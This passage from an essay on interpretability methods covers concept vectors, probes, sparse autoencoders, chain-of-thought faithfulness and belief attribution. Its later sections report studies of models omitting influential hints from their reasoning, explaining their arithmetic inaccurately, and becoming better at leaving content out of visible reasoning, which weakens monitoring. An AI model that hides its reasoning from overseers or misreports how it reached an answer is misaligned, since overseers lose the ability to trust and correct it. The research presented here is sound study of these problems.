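as ε shrinks to zero. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, v is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra photos.

| Photo | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |

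S is positive for three of the four photos, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score ignores the size of S, so photo B counts as much as photo A even though its zebra score is only a tenth as sensitive to stripes.

Any two sets of photos will produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This check removed a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for recognising zebras.

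They also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. For one network the captions were always correct, and for the others random words replaced some or all of them. To find out what each network had learned to use, they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

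In one application, the network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV indicated that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 was influencing the network's predictions of grade 1, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight, a conclusion she could draw without anyone having found a circuit.

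### Concept bottleneck models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed building the concepts into the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of human concepts, then bases its answer on those predictions alone. An animal classifier might score a photo for stripes, hooves and a mane, and pass only these three numbers to its final stage. If it mistakes a horse for a zebra, a user might see that the stripes score was 0.9, change it to 0.1, and watch the answer change to "horse".

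Barez and colleagues describe the drawbacks. Accuracy falls if the list leaves out something relevant. A later design restores the accuracy by letting the bottleneck carry extra information, but nobody can interpret that information. Other designs learn how the concepts depend on one another, or use a large pretrained model to suggest the list. A fixed list can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to include. A bottleneck also can't explain a network already trained without one, such as the chatbot.

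### Where the definitions put this work

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place concept-based interpretability outside mechanistic interpretability without arguing for it, but their definition suggests a reason. A concept-based explanation such as "the network classified the image as a zebra because of the stripes" leaves out how the network got from pixels to stripes, and from stripes to "zebra".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts concept-based interpretability as mechanistic. Its 29 authors include Martin Wattenberg, who also worked on TCAV. The review defines mechanistic interpretability as work on the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise, and it describes two routes to it. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and ask what role each component plays. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a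 role, such as detecting stripes, and look for a component that fills it. Either route can lead to the same match between component and role. Rabiza's account of how scientists discover mechanisms similarly allows them to start from either parts or subtasks.

Circuit research also starts from a human concept, so a rule against doing so would exclude much of the work widely called mechanistic. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a researcher looking for a circuit first chooses a task, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and the network may not divide up its work that way. They cite a 2024 study by Joseph Miller and colleagues in which circuits matched the model's average performance on a task but poorly predicted its behavior on individual examples.

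Sharkey and colleagues say researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to confirm by other means, such as causal interventions.

Barez and colleagues treat concept-based methods as a separate family, halfway between behavioural and mechanistic ones. In their view, mechanistic work must engage with a network's internals and make causal claims based on interventions, so concept-based work such as probing becomes mechanistic once researchers intervene on what they have found. They say concept bottleneck models "could be considered mechanistic" already, because these models manipulate the computation directly. They also think concept-based methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis and sometimes complement it. For example, a probe might flag deceptive reasoning, and an intervention could help show whether this was a false alarm, but finding out why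 the model deceives would take more rigorous mechanistic work.

None of these three groups would accept a labelled direction by itself as a mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues would accept one that someone has tested by intervention, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not.

### Non-causal or only incomplete?

A TCAV score depends on two links. The link between the concept and the direction is correlational, because the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the example photos. The direction's link to the zebra score is causal, because the derivative is the exact rate at which the score would change if someone moved the activations in that direction. The derivative is computed through the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on stripes and zebras occurring together.

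The link between concept and direction is the weaker one. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. They suggest this reflects the suits or ties a CEO may wear. A TCAV score for "CEO" might then measure sensitivity to suits, which would be a causal finding about the wrong concept.

The causal link has a limit too, because a derivative describes only very small changes. Suppose the zebra score rises with stripes up to some level and then stays flat, and every zebra photo is already past that level. Then S is zero for every photo, and so is the TCAV score, even though removing the stripes would ruin the classification. A researcher could detect this by removing the direction.

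So TCAV's explanations are causal but incomplete. Like the tungsten explanation of the heavy cube, "it has stripes" identifies something that makes a difference but doesn't explain how.

A bottleneck model comes closer to what they want. If its final stage is a simple weighted sum, anyone can follow how the concept scores produce the answer. The earlier stage, where an ordinary network turns pixels into a score for a concept such as stripes, is still unexplained. If someone reverse engineered that stage, the two pieces of work together would form one mechanistic explanation.

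A more serious objection is that a network may not use human concepts at all. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them, and elephants by the texture of their skin. A researcher who tests such a model for the concept "fish" on ordinary holiday photos may get a high score and still misdescribe what the model detects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the extreme case of "alien concepts", which matter to the network's computation but which people can't understand even with help. The nearest human concept might still separate the examples fairly well.

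Of the four conditions, the explanation would fail the ontic one, because it would refer to something that isn't in the network. But this failure can't justify excluding the whole approach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every explanation contains some human theory. Some human concepts may well match what a network uses, so researchers have to check each concept separately.

### When a probed concept is part of the mechanism

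Supervised probes need this check most, because a model may not use the information that a probe finds. In a transformer, for example, information about a word can stay in the residual stream until the last layer because nothing erased it. A probe there might correctly classify the word as a noun, though no later component uses that fact. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in its training data. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want researchers to test probes on data that differ from the training data in relevant ways.

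The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when activations represent a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase them as information, use and misrepresentation. For the chatbot, they would work as follows.

- Information: the activations correlate with harmfulness well enough for a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
- Use: the chatbot relies on that information. If a researcher removes it, the chatbot gets worse at deciding what to refuse.
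- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong. If she copies the relevant part of them from a request for a bomb recipe into a request for a cake recipe, the chatbot becomes more likely to treat the cake as dangerous.

A successful probe meets only the information criterion. In some cases researchers have gone further, for example by editing the internal representation of the board in Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello moves, and checking whether its predicted moves changed to match.

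The criteria work best together. Sutter and colleagues' disconnected gender neuron would pass only the first criterion. Swapping the value of their carry feature changed the model's sums, so that feature did better on misrepresentation. But it did badly on use, because the model could add almost as well without it.

The use test can mislead as well. Self-repair may hide the loss of a feature the model relies on. Removal may also destroy unrelated information stored along the same direction, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that losing the probed concept caused it. Removing a random direction of the same size gives a rough idea of how much general damage to expect.

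There is good reason to count a concept that passes all three tests as part of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi should agree, because they describe a network's own procedure as computations over representations, and they use Harding's criteria to define representations. The tests don't reveal the computations, so such a finding isn't a full causal-mechanistic explanation, but it is misleading to put it in the same category as the correlation between shark attacks and ice cream.

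### Detecting a concept and steering with it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much success at reading a concept can differ from success at controlling it. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, language models generated texts with and without it. Some of the texts without it were deliberately difficult, such as those using a related word in a different sense. They scored detection with the same ranking measure that Smith and colleagues used for their harmfulness probes.

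For steering, they shifted the activations along each method's direction while the model responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

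| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

"Difference in means" subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and steering Gemma towards it. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or telling Gemma to include it.

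Counting words did nearly as well as the probe at detection without using Gemma's activations. The information was already in the text, so a high detection score alone is weak evidence of what Gemma does with it.

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. The probe may have found a poor direction for steering, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites brain-imaging work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues (2014) that suggests how this could happen. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The best way to detect the concept is to subtract the second neuron from the first, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But adding the concept to a text changes only the first neuron, so the activations move in the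 direction (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also changes the second neuron, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in means would be (1, 0), and that method did steer better than the probe in the benchmark.

TCAV could have the same problem, since a CAV also comes from a classifier. If the gradient of the zebra score in this example is (1, 2), the score rises at a rate of 1 along (1, 0) but falls at a rate of about 0.7 along (1, −1), scaled to length 1. TCAV would then indicate that the concept counts against "zebra" when it counts in favour. Repeating the procedure with new random photos might not reveal the mistake, because each new classifier could learn to cancel the noise in the same way.

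### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the hardest methods to classify. Researchers train them without specifying any concepts, so Sharkey and colleagues classify them as reverse engineering, a way of taking a network apart. But people or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and many reports go no further than these labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an autoencoder as "a set of linear probes without known labels". Once a feature has a label, a claim about it is much like a claim about a probe and needs the same kind of causal evidence.

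The lack of supervision doesn't remove human assumptions either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that two popular autoencoder designs assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Results also depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. A researcher who used only an autoencoder trained on general text might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no internal representation of refusal.

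Labels add another source of error. In a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, people gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT depending on which dataset the example texts came from. The AxBench results suggest a similar problem. The benchmark took its concepts from the autoencoder features' own labels on a public website, yet the features detected those concepts with a score of only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, so the autoencoders evidently often contained a good detector under some other label. They partly blame the automatic labelling, which tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. However, choosing features this way did not improve steering.

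Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. They measured how often each feature was active in each post, found the tag that this frequency predicted best, and kept only the strongest matches. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

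The results aren't directly comparable with those from the original benchmark. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of the original concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them. Because the features were selected, the result shows that some well-matched features steer well, but it is weaker evidence about a typical feature.

One of their filters used a feature's effect on the model's output to predict how well it would steer. Leaving this filter out made only a modest difference, so most of the success came from choosing features that correlated with the tags, and those features tended to have the expected effects. This is some evidence that, with well-labelled autoencoder features, researchers can control what they can read more often than the probe results suggest.

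Steering doesn't test whether the model normally relies on a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen use what they call "controlled damage", setting a feature to a chosen value throughout the text. In Harding's terms, they have evidence of information and something close to misrepresentation. To test use, they would have to remove the feature and see what the model could no longer do.

Barez and colleagues list autoencoders among mechanistic methods, but they also require interventions, so a feature known only from the texts that activate it most shouldn't qualify. It makes more sense to classify the findings than the method. A feature that has a label but has not been tested by intervention is a concept-based finding. A feature that passes Harding's tests is probably part of a mechanism. A tested circuit that connects several such features is a mechanistic explanation, at least in part.

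Even a circuit of this kind is incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues point out that autoencoders describe activations, while the mechanisms that transform those activations are in the network's weights and architecture. The features also miss part of the activations. When researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues added "error nodes" to their feature circuits to hold whatever the features miss. These nodes keep the calculation accurate, but nobody knows what they represent.

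## Does reading a model's chain of thought count as mechanistic?

Explaining the chatbot's refusal by pointing to the burglars in its chain of thought relies only on what the chatbot wrote, whereas labeling a direction in activation space involves looking inside the network. The philosopher David Chalmers counts chain-of-thought text as a possible source of evidence about a system's beliefs and goals, but under Google DeepMind's definition, reading it is black-box interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude it from mechanistic interpretability, arguing that the text comes from the system and not from the model.

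### One distribution, thousands of runs

Each run of a network gives one next-token distribution, so the surrounding software has to run it 4,000 times to produce a 4,000-token chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count even the simplest version of this loop, which always picks the most probable token, as a system. A model-level explanation can show why "burglars" was a likely next word at some point in the text, but not the whole route to the refusal, because that also depends on which tokens the software picked.

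Let x be the question, c₁ to cₙ the tokens of the chain of thought, and a the answer, treated as one token. If the software samples from the network's probabilities without adjusting them, then

P(c₁, …, cₙ, a | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × P(a | x, c₁, …, cₙ)

Each factor on the right comes from a single run of the network. The product on the left belongs to the system.

The same equation supports an objection to the exclusion. The last factor depends on c₁ to cₙ as well as on x, so the chain of thought is an input to the run that produces the answer. It is an intermediate variable in the system's computation, much as the sum of the first two digits was in the network that added three digits. It is also easier to work with, because researchers don't have to search for the neurons that hold it. They can delete a sentence or change a number and run the network again. In an ordinary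 transformer, only the text has to carry over from one run to the next. The software usually stores activations from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.

However, x also appears in the last factor, so the network might work out the answer directly from the question without using the text in between. Researchers have to find out how much the text matters in each case.

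They also have to find out separately whether the text is true. The sentence about burglars might make a refusal more likely even though the network only wrote it because the word "lock" often came before refusals in its training data. The text would then affect the answer while giving the wrong reason for it. Or the network might compute the refusal as soon as it processes the question, then write an accurate account of why that has no effect on the answer.

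### Does the text affect the answer?

Early tests edited the chain of thought to see whether the answer changed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter language model reason about multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence to see what it would answer. The complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a third set, OpenBookQA. The model already got 96% of the easier science questions right without any reasoning, so there were few wrong answers for the reasoning to correct.

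They also inserted mistakes, and in one problem the number written in the reasoning clearly affected the result. In that problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share owning at least four is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer was slightly closer to 6%.

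Two other tests checked for hidden ways in which the text might help. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, which suggests that the model wasn't storing information in its choice of words. These results date from 2023, and the reasoning tested averaged four sentences. Later models are trained specifically on long reasoning, and their chains of thought can run to thousands of words.

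Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied one of these later models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on ten hard maths questions. They used one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each question, averaging 144 sentences. Cutting off a text this long and forcing an answer can mislead. A sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal" may lead to the right answer, but only after the model has done the conversion, so an answer forced right after that sentence will still be wrong.

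So they let the model finish. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations with S in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence there. They kept the new sentences that differed in meaning from S and compared the final answers:

importance of S = D(answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept)

where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 80% of the time with S and 40% without it, the importance of S is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

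When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. Resampling instead picked out sentences that made plans or expressed doubt about earlier steps, presumably because the calculations usually followed once the model had a plan.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. As the model continued with its first approach, its chance of reaching the right answer fell. That chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 bits, identified the conflict with 20, and eventually worked out why 20 was wrong.

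Resampling has an advantage over inserting mistakes because the model writes every alternative itself, so it doesn't have to continue from text it would never have produced. But resampling can still miss causes, because if the model would have reached the same idea a few sentences later, replacing the sentence that contains it changes little, even if this particular answer depended on that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis doesn't fully deal with this problem, which is the counterpart of self-repair inside a network.

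### Does the text describe the computation?

Most evidence on whether a chain of thought is truthful comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add something like "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question and pick out the cases where the model switches to A. Since the hint changed the answer in these cases, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

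The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on the same six kinds of hint. The rates at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

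These percentages are imprecise because they depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A gap of that size between two studies could come from the scoring alone, but the gap between 25% and 89.9% is much too large for that.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many components and any readable account of it must leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought failed the test. But when they replaced the failing texts with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one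 model and type of hint. They count this as evidence of faithfulness. It shows that the text affected the answer, but a false account can also affect the answer.

Their other argument uses repeated sampling. If a model omits the hint only because it is being selective, some of its other attempts at the same question should include it. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of the examples. Even the high figure for the professor hint is compatible with a low rate per attempt. A model that mentions the hint in one attempt out of ten, independently each time, will do so at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Someone monitoring a model reads the chain of thought that led to the action, so a mention in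 some other attempt doesn't help them much.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can act through text that never mentions it. For instance, a hint favouring A might lead the model to list points in favour of A, and those points might then lead it to choose A. The points could all be correct, and the model might really have used them. But a reader would think they had decided the answer, when the model would have chosen differently without the hint. For someone who wants to know why the answer changed, leaving out the hint is as bad as a false statement.

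### Carrying the one

In experiments with hints, researchers know one cause of the answer and check whether the text mentions it. They can compare the text with the computation more directly when they know something about the computation itself. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

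They found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between about 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 is carried, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its actual method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to add through whatever internal changes improved its predictions.

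In this case, the model wrote its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. People often use the case to show that a chain of thought can't be trusted, but strictly it is about explanations written after the answer.

If the model writes out the school method first, however, later runs of the network take "carry the 1" as input. A researcher could change the 1 to a 0 and see whether the answer becomes 85. If it does, the sentence about carrying is true of the system, though it was false of the single run that produced 95 without any working. Within each run, the network may still find 6 + 9 by a route that the text doesn't mention.

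So the distinction between model and system determines what the sentence has to match to be true, as well as which label applies. This is also why reading the sentence is not enough, because the same words could appear in both cases, and only an experiment would show whether they affected the answer.

### By-product or working memory?

On easy questions, a chain of thought may often be just a plausible-sounding story that accompanies a computation done elsewhere, as the science questions suggest. Some people conclude from results like these that this is true of chains of thought in general, but it is much less plausible for hard questions because of how transformers work.

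Within a single run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a problem that needs too many steps, each depending on the one before, can't be solved in one run. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by counting the elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, on the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through readable text. Operations that can happen in parallel don't add to the count. For example, summing four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at once and then the results combined.

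For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they calculated an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

steps for a text of T tokens, which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to what the network can do in a single run. Writing a token and running the network again makes thousands more available.

This argument shows that long sequential reasoning has to pass through the text, but not that people will be able to follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the text to be readable mainly because models first learn to imitate human writing, and they warn that much heavier training on solving problems could change that. We also can't tell from the limit which problems are out of reach, because it is only an upper bound and the mathematical results about what shallow computations can't do rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures.

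Recent models can do a lot in a single run. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One finding is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

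The limit on sequential steps still holds, but models can now solve much harder problems within it. Deeper networks don't seem to be the main cause. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Perhaps newer models do more in parallel or make better use of the layers they have. A student's 40 minutes may also include a lot of work that a network can do in parallel or recall from training.

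This means that people who explain models by reading their reasoning can miss more of what happens between written steps. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may also write reasoning it doesn't need, so researchers have more reason to test whether its answer depends on the text. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

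Some experimental models can carry out a long chain of reasoning without producing any text, because they feed a vector of activations back to the first layer in place of a word. Sheffield and colleagues propose a standard for when a written step should still count as readable. Roughly, the model must have learned to produce the step by imitating human material. Its vocabulary must not later have been expanded with private symbols or vectors, and it must not have been trained to treat words as code for some other kind of data. The standard deliberately ignores whether ordinary later training has made the text hard to follow. Developers can use it to assess a design before they train the model, but a model can meet the standard and still write reasoning that nobody understands.

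### Can a whole system have a mechanistic explanation?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the runs that produce a text as one large circuit. Each run is a copy of the same network, connected to earlier copies by the tokens they generated. On this view, the runs together form a bigger computation of the same general kind as a single run, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't have a causal-mechanistic explanation.

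Researchers can work around the randomness of sampling. To explain one answer, they can record the sampled tokens and hold them fixed, which makes the run repeatable. To explain what a system tends to do, they can resample many times, as Bogdan and colleagues did. Tools such as web search are harder to handle, though researchers can save the results they return.

The base-16 problem shows what such an explanation might look like. Besides resampling, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. They found links from the decision to recheck the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to the discovery that it conflicted with 19 (sentence 43), and from that discovery to a later return to the conflict (sentence 65). Sentence 12 was also linked to the final explanation of the error (sentence 66). They call this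 a tentative "CoT circuit". It has parts that do different things and are organised to produce a result, as Machamer, Darden and Craver require of a mechanism.

The evidence for it is still thin. Blocking attention puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Across the 20 chains of thought, the links found by blocking had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those found by resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods measure somewhat different things, since resampling also picks up indirect effects, but they agree so weakly that any single link could be wrong.

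The account also has large gaps because it doesn't explain how the network gets from one sentence to the next. Bogdan and colleagues began to address this by identifying attention heads that focus on a few sentences, often ones that make plans or check earlier work. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. A fuller explanation would treat sentences as the parts of the system and heads and features as the parts of each run, and would connect the two levels.

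Researchers don't yet agree on what to call such work. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) used the same approach to study how models reason from false premises. Prompting a model to first acknowledge that the premises were false improved its accuracy, and the important sentences shifted from recalling facts to planning and calculating. The paper presents this analysis as a way to understand the "mechanism" behind the improvement, but contrasts it with typical mechanistic interpretability, which works with neurons and circuits. Google DeepMind's definition covers only part of *Thought Anchors*, because blocking attention uses the network's internals but resampling uses only the text.

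Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept a sentence-level account as causal-mechanistic and still assign it to a separate science of systems. But they point out that a feature inside a model may be only a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system. In the base-16 example, the model calculates 419,430 in sentence 32 and checks it in sentence 46. A feature active during the check might mean something like "the number found earlier", and a researcher who studied only that run could describe the feature correctly without learning where the number came from. To explain the answer, she would have to trace the number back to the earlier text and then to the runs that produced that text.

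## Do attributions of belief and goals count as mechanistic?

Someone might explain the chatbot's refusal by saying it believed the user didn't own the lock and wanted to avoid helping a thief. Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that such explanations will be as central to understanding AI systems as they are to understanding people. He treats the search for them mainly as a branch of mechanistic interpretability, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi place it outside the field.

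### Why active concepts are not enough

Suppose a researcher finds that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model. Chalmers points out that the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding that "not" is also active wouldn't fully settle which, because a list of active concepts doesn't show which part of the thought the "not" applies to.

Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A model might represent that banks often refuse loans to members of some group. If it believes this, it may be right about the world, but if it has this as a goal, it may discriminate. It could also suppose this for the sake of argument, or give it a probability of 30%.

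Chalmers therefore proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a system that takes the computational facts about an AI and lists its propositional attitudes over time. His example is a program playing chess. "Credence" means degree of belief.

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
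| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

No log could be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or those that match a search. In a neural network, he expects the activations to encode active judgements and the weights to encode standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He also describes extending this to "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and "mechanism logging", which would identify the internal mechanisms responsible.

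### A disagreement about a word, and what remains of it

Chalmers classifies interpretability research by dividing it three times.

| What he divides | One branch | The other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Behavioural: analyses inputs and outputs | Mechanistic: analyses internal mechanisms |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Algorithmic: finds the procedures a system runs, such as circuits | Representational: finds what its internal states stand for |
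| Representational interpretability | Conceptual: finds concepts, such as "cat" | Propositional: finds attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that the cat is asleep |

Chalmers allows for exceptions, because a researcher can also infer a system's beliefs and desires from its choices alone, which is behavioural work. In the 1970s, philosophers disagreed about what evidence an interpreter could use to work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers replaces Lewis's physical facts with computational ones, such as a network's weights, activations and history.

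Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Chalmers's paper and don't seem to disagree with him about any facts. Both sides think networks have internal representations and value interventions as evidence of what those represent. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one based on beliefs and goals.

Much of the disagreement is about what "mechanistic" means. Chalmers uses "mechanistic interpretability" in its newer, broader sense. The original sense covered only what he calls algorithmic interpretability, and he would presumably agree that a list of beliefs isn't mechanistic in that sense.

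Naming a belief or goal can explain how a result came about if the belief or goal is an internal state that helped cause the result. The goal in a thought log would be such a state. It would exist before the move it helps to cause, so a researcher could change it and see whether the move changes. Although "it moved the queen because it wanted to win" can resemble the explanations by purpose that Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", it differs from them because the heart's purpose isn't a part of the heart.

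An accurate chess log would therefore be a causal explanation, but one with large gaps. Two programs could have the same log even if one searched thousands of continuations to judge that the queen move wins and the other recognised the position from its training games. A reader could learn from the log why the program chose f8 over other squares, but not how it worked out that f8 would win. Chalmers seems to accept this, since he lists mechanism logging as an addition to the thought log.

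### How a state gets its content

A log entry can be true only if something determines that an internal state is about, say, winning at chess rather than something else. Philosophers have many theories of what determines this, but Chalmers finds that most rely on information, use or both. Information and use are also two of Harding's three criteria for representation.

The information principle is that a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those during training. The use principle is that a state represents X if it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. The information principle works well for perception, as with a neuron that fires at edges of a certain angle, but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle works better for those but often allows several interpretations, so many theories now combine the two.

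Use also helps to distinguish goals from beliefs. Roughly, a system wants p if it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. So researchers can't infer a system's goals from its actions without assuming something about its beliefs. A chess program that gives away its queen might want to win but have misjudged the position, or it might have judged it correctly and want to lose. To tell which, researchers need to see its moves in many positions or find evidence inside the program.

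Current methods suit beliefs much better than goals. To train a probe for a belief, a researcher needs examples where she knows whether the proposition is true, but to train one for a goal in the same way, she would already have to know the system's goals.

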